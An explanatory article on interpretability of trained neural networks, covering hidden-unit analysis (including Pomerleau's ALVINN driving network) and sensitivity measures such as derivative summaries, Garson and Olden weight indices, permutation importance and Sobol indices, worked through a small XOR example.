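# Sensitivity analysis and hidden-unit analysis of trained neural networks

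## What is inside a trained network, and what would it mean to know what it learned?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar steps. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as one score for "dog" and one for "cat". The steps depend on adjustable constants, from a handful in the smallest networks to many billions in a large language model. Engineers don't choose these values; a training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

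Sensitivity analysis and hidden-unit analysis are two ways of finding out what training produced in a neural network. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the input changes. In hidden-unit analysis, a researcher tries to work out what each of the network's internal elements does. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, matches each method to a difficulty. The computation in a deep network is too long to follow, so sensitivity analysis reduces it to direct links from input to output. Individual inputs, such as pixels, also mean little on their own, so researchers turned to hidden units to look for more meaningful quantities. Bau describes this as work on image classifiers after 2012, but people were already studying the units of small networks in the 1980s.

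### Units and layers

The internal element is the unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant of its own, the weight for that input, and adds up the products together with one more constant, the bias. It then passes the sum z through a fixed curve f, the activation function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, a:

z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

a = f(z)

Two activation functions matter most here. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that maps any weighted sum z to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a sigmoid unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. On the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its weighted sum is 0.87 and its activation is about 0.70.

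Units are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each unit receives all the activations from the previous layer. The task determines what the input and output layers hold, but not what the units between them should compute, so those are called hidden units. Without the curve f, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

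A very small network shows the difference, and it will serve as the test case from here on. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Let each input be 0 or 1. The network then computes "exactly one of the two", the function logicians call exclusive or (XOR):

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
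| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, x1 + x2 is 2, so h1 is 2 and h2 is 2 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. Each term is one unit's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Here h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute this function. Such a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with one straight line, and no straight line puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. The hidden layer maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which a straight line can separate from the activations for the other two inputs. Jurafsky and Martin give the same weights, which they credit to a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version also applies a ReLU to the output, which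 leaves the four answers unchanged. Somebody chose these weights by hand, so we know how the network works, which makes it useful for checking a method.

### Training, and the derivative it runs on

Real networks get their weights from gradient descent. Training starts from small random weights and a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad. For a language model the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The procedure then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed put. This rate is the partial derivative of the loss L with respect to the weight w, written ∂L/∂w. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

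new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over a great many examples.

The derivatives come from the chain rule. When one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. Jurafsky and Martin use the function L = c(a + 2b) with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2. It can be computed in three steps: d = 2b = 2, e = a + d = 5, and L = c·e = −10. The effect of b is found by working backwards. L changes by −2 for each unit of e, because c is −2. e changes by 1 for each unit of d, and d changes by 2 for each unit of b. So ∂L/∂b = −2 × 1 × 2 = −4. As a check, raising b from 1 to 1.01 changes L from −10 to −10.04. When several paths lead from one quantity to another, the products for each path are added. Backpropagation does this calculation over a whole network, starting from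 the last step. It reuses the shared factors, so one backward pass computes every derivative.

Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights while the example stays fixed. Sensitivity analysis uses the same method, but fixes the weights and takes the derivatives of an output with respect to the inputs. Together, these derivatives form the output's gradient at a given input. For the sigmoid unit above, the slope of the curve is a(1 − a), or about 0.21 at the activation of 0.70. Multiplying this slope by each of the three weights gives sensitivities of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.19.

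These sensitivities depend on the input as well as the weights. If another input raises the same unit's sum to 10, the sigmoid is nearly flat, with a slope below 0.0001, so all three sensitivities almost vanish even though the weights haven't changed. A ReLU's slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. At exactly zero the slope is undefined, so software has to assign it a value by convention (Jurafsky and Martin use 1).

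### Responding, acting, representing

Suppose a researcher finds a hidden unit in an image classifier that is highly active on photographs of dogs. Calling it a "dog unit" combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A unit's response depends on the path from the input to the unit, which researchers can study by feeding in many images and recording the activations. Its effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights and everything downstream. Recording activations cannot establish this effect, because a unit that activates for every dog may have outgoing weights close to zero. The direct test is to change the activation and watch the output, for instance by ablation, which replaces the activation with a fixed value or one taken from another input. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how language model researchers keep arguing over this split between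 correlational and causal evidence, first in one community and then in another. Their strictest definition of "mechanistic" work excludes studies that only match activations to inputs.

Knowing when a unit is active and how it affects the output does not settle what it represents. In the toy network, h2 is active for only one of the four inputs, (1, 1), where it subtracts twice its activation from y. It could represent "both inputs are on" or "the total is more than 1", because the two descriptions agree on all four inputs. They differ at (2, 0), where h2 is active with only one input on.

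Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, which means that every trained network contains representations by definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that on this usage the word no longer picks out anything in particular. Philosophers who want representations to explain behaviour require more than a correlation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the most practical list of criteria for a network's components: information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation.

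Information is the cheap part. The standard measure is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. Yetman writes it as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, its average surprise, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once Y is known. If the four toy inputs are equally likely, h2 carries 0.81 bits about whether both inputs are on, which is all there is to know. But h1 carries exactly as much, because it equals 2 in that case and no other. The measure is also symmetric, so if a unit carries information about dogs, then dogs carry the same amount about the unit. And it turns up everywhere: tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, with no system there to represent anything.

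Researchers usually look for information in a large network by training a probe, a small, separate classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information, and adds that the score depends on the probe and dataset as well as on the network. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether later computation in the network depends on it.

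Showing that a network uses the information in a hidden unit is harder than it looks. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the inks the printer had in stock, but only the information about the streets helps its owner get around. The kind of use also matters, since someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map isn't using it as a map. Similarly, a drop in accuracy after ablating a hidden unit is weak evidence about the unit's content, because damage to almost any part of the network may lower accuracy. The output has to change in the particular way expected from the proposed content. For example, turning up a supposed dog unit should make the network treat a cat picture as a dog picture.

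The last requirement is that a representation can be wrong, which distinguishes it from information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Statistical correlation doesn't meet the requirement either, because a loose correlation is weak, not mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating misrepresentation as a kind of representation.

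Suppose the dog unit responds to a fox. The response is an error if the unit represents dogs, but not if it represents dogs and some foxes. The unit's responses alone cannot settle which it represents, because any stray response can be included in the definition. The rest of the network can provide further evidence. If later layers process the activation as they do for dogs, and training kept the unit because it helped to label dogs, there is some reason to call the response to the fox a mistake. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a general account along these lines, in which internal states correlate with or correspond to the world and interact in internal processes, and both help the system perform a task. Learning is one of the processes that produce such arrangements.

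Yetman's account is close to Harding's but does not make error a condition. It requires only that the state carry usable information, that its use enable robust behaviour, and that it play a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman argues that someone who always holds the map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost but still has a map. That seems right about maps, but for hidden units, only the error condition stops a researcher from stretching any label to fit the evidence.

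Writers on neural networks use "feature" both for a pattern of activation and for what that pattern represents, sometimes in the same paragraph. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the two, calling the pattern the vehicle of the representation and what it represents the content.

### One unit each, or many units together

So far the vehicle has been a single unit, but it can also be a group of units. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, such as one for cats and another for sharks. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Barez and colleagues trace distributed representation to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986, including Hinton's demonstration that a network could learn such patterns on its own.

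A distributed code can represent more things than a local code with the same number of units. Ten units that are each on or off can represent ten things if each unit stands for one, but they have 2^10 = 1,024 different patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what the network learns about cats partly applies to lynxes. The drawback is that a pattern can be ambiguous when several things are present. If four units stand for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", a red square beside a blue circle switches on all four, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Losing a unit from a local code removes the representation of one thing, while losing one from a distributed code makes the representations of many things less precise.

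Individual units in a distributed code can still be interpretable. If the units stand for "has fur", "lives in water" and "hunts", then the code for *animals* is distributed while the code for those *properties* is local, and every unit has a plain description. The units Hinton found in 1986 were interpretable in this way. Polysemantic units are harder to interpret because they respond strongly to things with no evident connection. Researchers have long disputed whether such units are the norm in large networks.

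### The neuron in a transformer

That dispute is now mostly about language models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. First comes attention, which moves information between positions, and then a block called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out some rescaling,

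h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

The MLP block contains an ordinary hidden layer, whose units researchers call neurons. A neuron has a list of input weights, one for each number in the residual stream, and computes its activation from the weighted sum. It also has a list of output weights of the same length, which it multiplies by the activation and adds to the stream. The output weights are fixed after training, so the input text can scale the vector that the neuron adds or reverse its direction, but can't otherwise change it.

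The original design used a ReLU, so activations were never negative. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated block called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. One set feeds the gate, a smooth relative of the ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative sums. The other gives a plain weighted sum, which is multiplied by the gate's output to produce the activation. Because the plain sum can be negative, the activation can be too. For example, if the residual stream had only two numbers and a neuron's output vector were (0.5, −1), an activation of 3 would add (1.5, −3), while an activation of −2 would add (−1, 2), which points in the opposite direction.

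There is a mathematical reason to look at these neurons rather than at single numbers in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special to the computation. Nothing similar singles out the individual numbers in the stream, because the model computes the same thing if the stream's coordinates are rotated and the weights that read and write it are adjusted to match. So there is no particular reason to expect the 500th number in the stream to have a meaning, though the 500th neuron might.

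## How was a small driving network explained unit by unit?

ALVINN, a road-following network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a van with only four hidden units. In a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he studied each unit and then how they worked together, which was possible because there were so few. His method drew on two studies of slightly earlier networks, one focused on how inputs drive a hidden unit and the other on where a hidden unit's output goes.

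### Sonar echoes and shaded surfaces

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published an analysis of networks that classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder or a rock of roughly the same shape. The networks received each echo as 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a short stretch of time, and had one output for "cylinder" and one for "rock". *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the public copy of the data, lists 111 cylinder echoes and 97 rock echoes, recorded from many angles.

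When the training and test sets covered the same range of angles, a network with no hidden units classified 73.1% of new echoes correctly. Two hidden units raised the score to 85.7% and twelve to 90.4%, but 24 did slightly worse than twelve. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar known one, scored 82.7%. Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have heard details in the raw signal that the 60 numbers leave out.

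To find out what the hidden units had learned, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied each input by the weight connecting it to a hidden unit. For one echo and one unit, this gives 60 products, which show how much each frequency band raised or lowered the unit's weighted sum. They then used cluster analysis to find echoes with similar products. This technique treats each list of numbers as a point in space, groups the closest points, and joins those groups into larger ones until all the points belong to a single tree. They interpreted the resulting groups as properties of the whole echo, such as how wide a band of frequencies it covered.

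The products explain why a hidden unit becomes active, but not what its activation is for. The two differed in a network that Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. They trained it to estimate how strongly a surface curves, and in which direction, from the shading in an image. The training set contained 2,000 images of smooth surfaces lit from different directions. The network had 122 inputs, 27 hidden units and 24 outputs, and after about 40,000 presentations its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

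Most of the hidden units had incoming weights that favoured a bar of light at a particular angle. Neuroscientists had found cells with the same preference in the visual cortex of cats, and generally took them to be detectors for the edges of objects. But these hidden units could not have learned to detect sharp edges, because Sejnowski and Lehky had kept them out of the training images. The outgoing weights showed that some units mainly affected the outputs for the direction of greatest curvature, and others separated convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units with circular patterns of incoming weights helped to distinguish the larger curvature from the smaller.

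Physiologists already called the pattern of inputs that drives a cell its receptive field. Sejnowski and Lehky proposed the term "projective field" for the pattern of connections a unit makes to the next stage. In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988), they again argued that neural function arises from both fields. They still interpreted the fields by eye. Some receptive fields were irregular, and they suspected that certain units worked in combinations that examining one unit at a time could not reveal.

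### What ALVINN's weights showed

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, set out to measure what Sejnowski and Lehky had judged by eye. He wanted to know how the network processed a road image so that he could predict where it was likely to fail, because a driving system's failures can be catastrophic.

ALVINN's input was a camera image reduced to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers between −1 and 1. Every pixel fed all four hidden units, and every hidden unit fed all 30 outputs. The outputs formed a row of steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, list 3,994 weights including biases, with 961 × 4 into the hidden layer and 5 × 30 out of it. The units used a version of the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, so a hidden unit could have a negative activation.

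ALVINN learned to steer from a person's driving. Good drivers rarely stray from their lane, so the system also shifted and rotated each camera image to simulate a van that had gone off course, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. The training target was a smooth bump of activation centred on the correct steering direction, rather than a single active output unit. Training took less than five minutes. On a 140-metre test road at 5 miles per hour, ALVINN kept the van an average of 6.9 cm from the centre, compared with 5.7 cm for the human trainer. According to the publisher's description of Pomerleau's 1993 book, ALVINN drove 21.2 miles on a highway in traffic without interruption.

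Pomerleau began with weight diagrams, which many researchers were already using. A weight diagram shows each of a unit's weights as a square, white for positive and black for negative, with larger squares for larger weights. These diagrams suited ALVINN unusually well because its inputs formed a picture, so the weights from those inputs did too, and its outputs were ordered from left to right.

In a network trained on roads of a fixed width, one hidden unit had positive weights from a road-shaped patch on the left of the image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn. If the road appears on the left, the van is too far to the right and should steer left, so the unit looks like a detector for that situation. That description is incomplete, however. The weights from the middle of the patch were negative, so the unit depended more on the road's borders than on its surface. A road just right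 of centre also excited it slightly, and it weakly supported a slight right turn.

Another unit had positive weights for roads slightly left and slightly right of centre, and supported a shallow turn in either direction. That unit alone does not determine which way to steer. As Waibel points out, the network has to combine it with other active units, so even four hidden units were enough for a distributed representation.

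The features that units detected also depended on the roads in the training set. When Pomerleau trained a network on roads of varying width, it developed units that responded to a single road edge and supported a broad range of steering directions. Networks trained on highways detected the painted lane markers. An explanation of one ALVINN network therefore did not necessarily apply to another with the same architecture.

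Pomerleau acknowledged that the diagrams did not fully explain the network. The edge-detecting unit had large weights from the far right column of the image, which he could not fit into his explanation. Another unit, which he considered more typical than the easily explained ones, had weights with a visible structure but no obvious purpose. The diagrams also could not show how several units jointly produced a steering direction.

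### Measuring a unit's contribution

Pomerleau therefore developed a method he called hidden unit sensitivity analysis. He varied the road across its whole range of positions and orientations and recorded what happened. Despite its name, the method does not use derivatives, which measure the effect of a very small change in an input. Pomerleau and Touretzky later presented it at a robotics conference in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993).

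Pomerleau first showed the network images in which the road was further left or right and pointed in different directions. He recorded one hidden unit's activation for each image and plotted the results as a surface over a grid of road positions and orientations. This resembles a classic neuroscience experiment in which a researcher shows an animal many stimuli and records from one cell. The plot showed that the puzzling unit's activation was positive for roads on the left or heading left, and negative for roads on the right or heading right.

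In the second step, Pomerleau plotted the hidden unit's weight to the correct output, the one for the best steering direction, at each road position and orientation. The unit's weights are fixed, but the plotted value varies because the correct output changes with the road. The surface was high where the van should turn left and had a valley where it should go straight. The valley ran diagonally across the grid because a road in the centre that heads left requires the same steering as a road on the left that heads straight.

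He then multiplied the two surfaces together, point by point, to get the unit's contribution to the correct output. This changes the interpretation of the unit:

| Road in the image | Activation | Weight to the correct output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left or heading left | positive | positive | large and positive |
| Near the centre, heading almost straight | negative | negative | positive |
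| Calling for an extreme right turn | negative | negative | small and positive |

In the weight diagram, the unit in the second row looks like a unit for left turns, but it also helps the van go straight ahead, because a negative activation times a negative weight is positive. With invented numbers, an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 would add 0.4 to the correct output's weighted sum. A ReLU unit could not give support in this way. Pomerleau saw this as an advantage of activation functions that are symmetric around zero, because a hidden unit can be useful at both ends of its range.

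The unit's contribution fell below zero for only a few road images, so it almost never pushed the output away from the correct answer. These figures are easy to trust because ALVINN has a single hidden layer. The unit feeds directly into the output, so setting its activation to zero (a form of ablation) would remove exactly its contribution from the output's sum.

### Two units that seemed to do harm

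The same calculation can cover the whole network, because the four hidden units' contributions to the correct output add up to its weighted sum, apart from the bias. Pomerleau did this for a network trained on single-lane roads. The total was positive for every position and orientation, though somewhat lower for sharp left turns. Where one hidden unit contributed little, another contributed more to compensate.

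But only units 1 and 3 provided that support. Units 2 and 4 had a negative effect on the correct output for almost every road image, so half of the hidden layer seemed to make the van drive worse.

Pomerleau doubted this because, if the two units were only harmful, training should have shrunk their outgoing weights towards zero. Gradient descent reduces weights that increase the error, and his training also used weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The argument isn't conclusive, since gradient descent can settle on an imperfect solution, but it was a good reason to keep looking.

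Unit 2 was active for a wide range of roads, so a researcher who looked only at its activations might well have taken it for a general road detector. To steer correctly, the network has to raise the right output and also keep the wrong ones low. Pomerleau found the unit's role by plotting the four units' contributions to a wrong output, 15 places away from the correct one in the row of 30.

Units 2 and 4 were essential for suppressing the wrong output, especially on roads that called for a shallow turn, where units 1 and 3 did little to suppress it. The wrong output's activation stayed close to −1 for every road position and orientation. Units 2 and 4 also lower the correct output, but this does little harm if they lower the wrong outputs by more. For example, if a unit subtracts 0.3 from the correct output's sum and 1.2 from a wrong output's sum, the correct output gains 0.9 relative to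 the wrong one. Similarly, unit h2 in the XOR network only subtracts but is still necessary.

This is the best result in the chapter, because neither the activations nor the contributions to the correct output would have revealed it. A unit's contribution depends on which output is examined, and the wrong choice can make a necessary unit look harmful. The result only partly explains the steering, however. Pomerleau plotted one wrong output, about half the row away from the correct one. That shows how the network avoids a gross mistake, but not how it selects between a slight left and a slightly sharper left, which accurate driving also requires.

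### Networks with a gap in their training

Pomerleau also tried the plots on networks he had reason to expect would fail. He trained one on a stretch of road with straight sections and right turns but no left turns, and left out the shifted and rotated images, so the network saw no examples of left turns. Its weight diagram gave little sign of a problem, but the plot of the correct output's activation showed that the network strongly suppressed the output it should have activated on roads that called for a left turn. He trained a second network only on straight road, and its plot showed failures on sharp turns in both directions, which would also have been hard to detect from the weights.

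These tests are convincing because Pomerleau knew in advance what was missing, but they are weaker evidence for the value of studying hidden units. The plots that exposed the gaps show the network's *output* for different roads, and anyone could have made them without looking inside the network, by testing it on a full range of turns. Much of the tests' success came from varying the input systematically. Pomerleau describes the method as, among other things, another way to measure performance, which can identify situations that need more training examples. The contributions could also show which hidden units were responsible for a failure.

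Systematic variation also has a limit, because it can reveal only what depends on the chosen dimensions. Waibel describes an example from ALVINN's training. Shifting and rotating a camera image leaves some pixels without a value. An early method filled these in from the nearest known pixel, which left smears, and the network learned to use the smears to determine the steering direction. If a researcher had varied only the position and orientation of a road in clean images, the plots would probably have looked fine.

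### Beyond roads: cluster analysis

Pomerleau recognised that driving suited his method, which needs important input properties that a researcher can vary smoothly. A road image has two obvious ones, but in speech or character recognition it is harder to know what to vary. A network that recognises letters, for example, often has to ignore where a letter appears and respond to how its parts are arranged. For speech, he suggested shifting the signal's frequency or stretching it in time, but he thought cluster analysis would probably be more informative for classification tasks in general.

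He also saw a way to combine the two methods. Cluster analysis can group inputs by the hidden activations they produce, without anyone deciding beforehand which property matters. A researcher can then look for a property that the inputs in a group share, guess that the network uses it, and vary it smoothly to check.

Pomerleau gives an example, which he says is invented, of a network that recognises letters. Suppose b, d and h fall into one group and f, g, p, q, t and y into another. A researcher might guess from these groups that the network uses a letter's vertical centre of mass, meaning how high or low most of its ink lies. To test this, the researcher could distort real letters to move their centres of mass, or draw nonsense shapes with centres of mass at various heights. If the guess is right, the activation of at least one hidden unit should change consistently as the centre of mass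 moves up or down.

A later analysis of a reading network illustrates why that caution was sensible. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria studied a network with 300 hidden units that converted written English into speech sounds. It had learned to pronounce all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set, including many irregular ones, and it correctly pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up words.

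Bullinaria first applied cluster analysis to the average hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound. The resulting tree looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups. Among 72 examples of the letter "i" in individual words, the tree seemed to separate the long sound in "tribe" from the short one in "hit", but it placed "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Someone relying on the tree would conclude that the network had learned the usual spelling rules but not the exceptions, which it in fact pronounced correctly.

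The mistake arises because the distance measure in cluster analysis counts a difference in any hidden unit's activation equally, whereas the network multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight. Some differences therefore have a large effect on the pronunciation and others have almost none, so two words can lie close together in the space of activations and still produce different sounds. The distances in Bullinaria's example were also too similar to support firm groups, with an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Training with 30 hidden units instead of 300 did not put the exceptions in the right place.

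Principal component analysis, which plots the points along the few directions in which they vary most, misplaced many of the same words. It too ignores the outgoing weights. Bullinaria instead plotted the hidden activations along the directions set by the output weights. For a given output, a word's position on this plot is the sum of the hidden units' contributions, the same quantity that Pomerleau plotted for ALVINN. It can be calculated even when the input does not vary smoothly.

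## How do you measure how much each input matters?

Few inputs suit Pomerleau's plots as well as roads do, and researchers often want a simpler result, a single number for how much each input matters. That number can mean at least three different things. A local slope is the change in the output per small change in the input. A total effect is the difference in output between using the input's actual value and using a baseline, such as zero. A share of variance is the fraction of the output's variation over many examples that comes from that input. The same input can have a slope of zero and a large total effect, so readers need to know which quantity a list of "importances" contains to interpret it.

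### Nudging one input

The simplest way to measure a slope needs no calculus. Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, explained it to programmers in 1991. Add a small amount δ to one input and run the network, subtract δ from the original value and run it again, then divide the difference between the outputs by the total change in the input:

slope ≈ (y(x + δ) − y(x − δ)) / 2δ

His example is a network that scores credit applications and turns down anyone below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.30:

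| Change to the application | New score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owns a home instead of renting | 0.31 | +0.01 |

Low income looks like the main reason for the refusal, though the rows are not fully comparable. Raising income has twice the effect of lowering it, so a single slope for income would average two different responses. Going from renting to owning is a switch between categories, so it can't be reduced to a 10% change.

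Like any slope, these results hold only for the current inputs. Klimasauskas warns that home ownership might matter most for another applicant. In a demonstration network he trained, the output responded mainly near the borders between regions where it was 0 and regions where it was 1. Elsewhere, a small nudge to an input did almost nothing, and he suggested making the nudge larger until the output changed.

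### Slopes over a whole dataset

Derivatives are more exact than nudges, and backpropagation supplies them for every input at once. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, describe a software package that computes them at every example in a dataset. With N examples, each input has N slopes, s1 to sN, and somebody has to decide how to summarise them. The common choices are:

- mean: (s1 + … + sN) / N
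- mean absolute: (|s1| + … + |sN|) / N
- root mean square: √((s1² + … + sN²) / N)
- maximum: the largest |s|

The plain mean can fail completely, as the toy XOR network shows. Let its two inputs take any values between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the unit square. Where x1 + x2 is less than 1, only h1 is active, so y = x1 + x2 and the slope for x1 is 1. Where x1 + x2 is more than 1, both hidden units are active, and

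y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

so the slope is −1. The line between the two regions cuts the square in half. The mean slope is therefore 0, as if x1 had no effect, although its size is 1 everywhere off the line. The other three summaries all equal 1.

*NeuralSens* deals with this by reporting the standard deviation of the slopes next to their mean. If both are near zero, the input has little effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is close to a straight line. Here the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which correctly indicates that the input's effect varies. Comparing inputs also requires a common scale, because recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its slope by 1,000.

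Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, bring most of these summaries into one family:

M(α) = ((|s1|^α + … + |sN|^α) / N)^(1/α)

M is the mean absolute slope when α is 1 and the root mean square slope when α is 2, and it approaches the maximum absolute slope as α goes to infinity. Each α corresponds to a different way of measuring the total size of the changes to the inputs and the resulting changes in the output, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore plot M against α for each input. They take a flat curve as a sign of a linear relationship, which is correct for functions whose slope changes smoothly but not always for ReLU networks. The toy network has a flat curve at 1 for both inputs, even though its output rises and then falls.

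Their main example is an invented function of several inputs, of which only three have any effect:

y = x1² + 2·x2 + 0.1·∛x3

Pizarroso and colleagues drew 50,000 examples from a normal distribution. The slope for x3 is about 0.03 at x3 = 1 but 3.3 at x3 = 0.001, because a cube root is steep near zero. Root-mean-square slopes and shuffling (described below) both ranked x3 as almost irrelevant, but its curve climbed steeply once α passed 4. They conclude that an input that is decisive in one region can look unimportant in the usual averages.

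That seems too strong for this function. The steep region is so narrow that moving x3 from −1 to 1 changes y by only 0.2, while the same move in x2 changes it by 4. The maximum slope also depends on how close the sampled values of x3 come to zero, so it tends to grow with sample size. The argument works better for an input that matters only when another input takes certain values, such as the setting of a backup pump that runs when the main pump fails. Someone who removed inputs with a low average slope might well remove that setting.

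### Indices computed from the weights

Some indices need no data, only the trained weights. For a network with one hidden layer, let w(i,j) be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v(j) the weight from that unit to the output. G. David Garson's index from 1991 works out each input's share of the absolute weights into a hidden unit, multiplies the share by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, and adds up over the hidden units:

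Garson(i) = Σj [ |w(i,j)| / Σm |w(m,j)| ] · |v(j)|

The last step rescales the results to total 100%. The connection-weight index, usually credited to the ecologist Julian Olden, is simpler and keeps the signs:

Olden(i) = Σj w(i,j) · v(j)

The signs matter when paths cancel. Suppose an input feeds two identical hidden units whose outgoing weights are 3 and −3. The input has no effect on the output. Olden's index for it is 0, but Garson's index can be large.

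*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) used simulated data with known relationships to test the methods ecologists were using. It compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real dataset whose true importances were unknown, so it could not show which method was right. In the simulations, the connection-weight index had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others, and was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's index, which ecologists used most, came last.

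This is good evidence against Garson's index and somewhat weaker evidence for Olden's. The true ranking in the simulation comes from the data, so a method can score poorly even if it correctly describes a network that learned something else. Both indices also ignore the activation functions, so Olden's sum equals the derivative only if every activation function has a slope of 1. In the toy network, the sum gives 1·1 + 1·(−2) = −1 for each input, which is the true slope in half of the square but has the wrong sign in the other half.

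Both indices are still used. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* applies Garson's to a network with six inputs that models the chemical treatment of plant material. *Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children* uses Olden's. It reports the largest positive value for the mode of delivery at birth, the largest negative value for having parents who are related, and a value near zero for family history of the disease. As in the toy network, a value near zero could also come from an effect that changes direction.

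### Shuffling, and shares of variance

Shuffling, or input permutation, needs the data but not the weights. A researcher randomly reassigns the values of one input, such as income, among the examples and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The resulting increase in the network's error measures that input's importance. If a network computes XOR and the four input pairs are equally likely, shuffling x1 makes the output wrong half the time, so this method detects an effect that the mean slope misses.

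Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, separate what an input does alone from what it does in combination with others. For independent inputs, the first-order index is

S(i) = Var( E[y | xi] ) / Var(y)

where E[y | xi] is the average output when xi has a given value and the other inputs vary freely. If fixing xi hardly changes that average, xi does little on its own. The total index is

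T(i) = E[ Var(y | all inputs except xi) ] / Var(y)

which is the variation that remains, on average, once every other input is known. The difference between T and S comes from interactions.

The indices for the toy network can again be calculated exactly. Over the unit square, the variance of y is 1/18. When x1 is fixed, the average output is 1/2 + x1(1 − x1), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.75 and has a variance of 1/180. Each input therefore has a first-order index of 0.1. The remaining 0.8 comes from their interaction, so each input has a total index of 0.9. If only the four corner points are used, the first-order indices drop to 0 and the interaction accounts for all the variance, because knowing one input of an XOR gives no information about the output.

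Shuffling and total indices are closely related. If the inputs are independent and the network fits the data perfectly, shuffling an input raises the mean squared error to 2·T(i)·Var(y), which is 0.1 here. The toy network, where x2 always gets the same number as x1, now has these values:

| Measure for x1 | Value | What the number gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 0 | average change per unit, with opposite signs cancelling |
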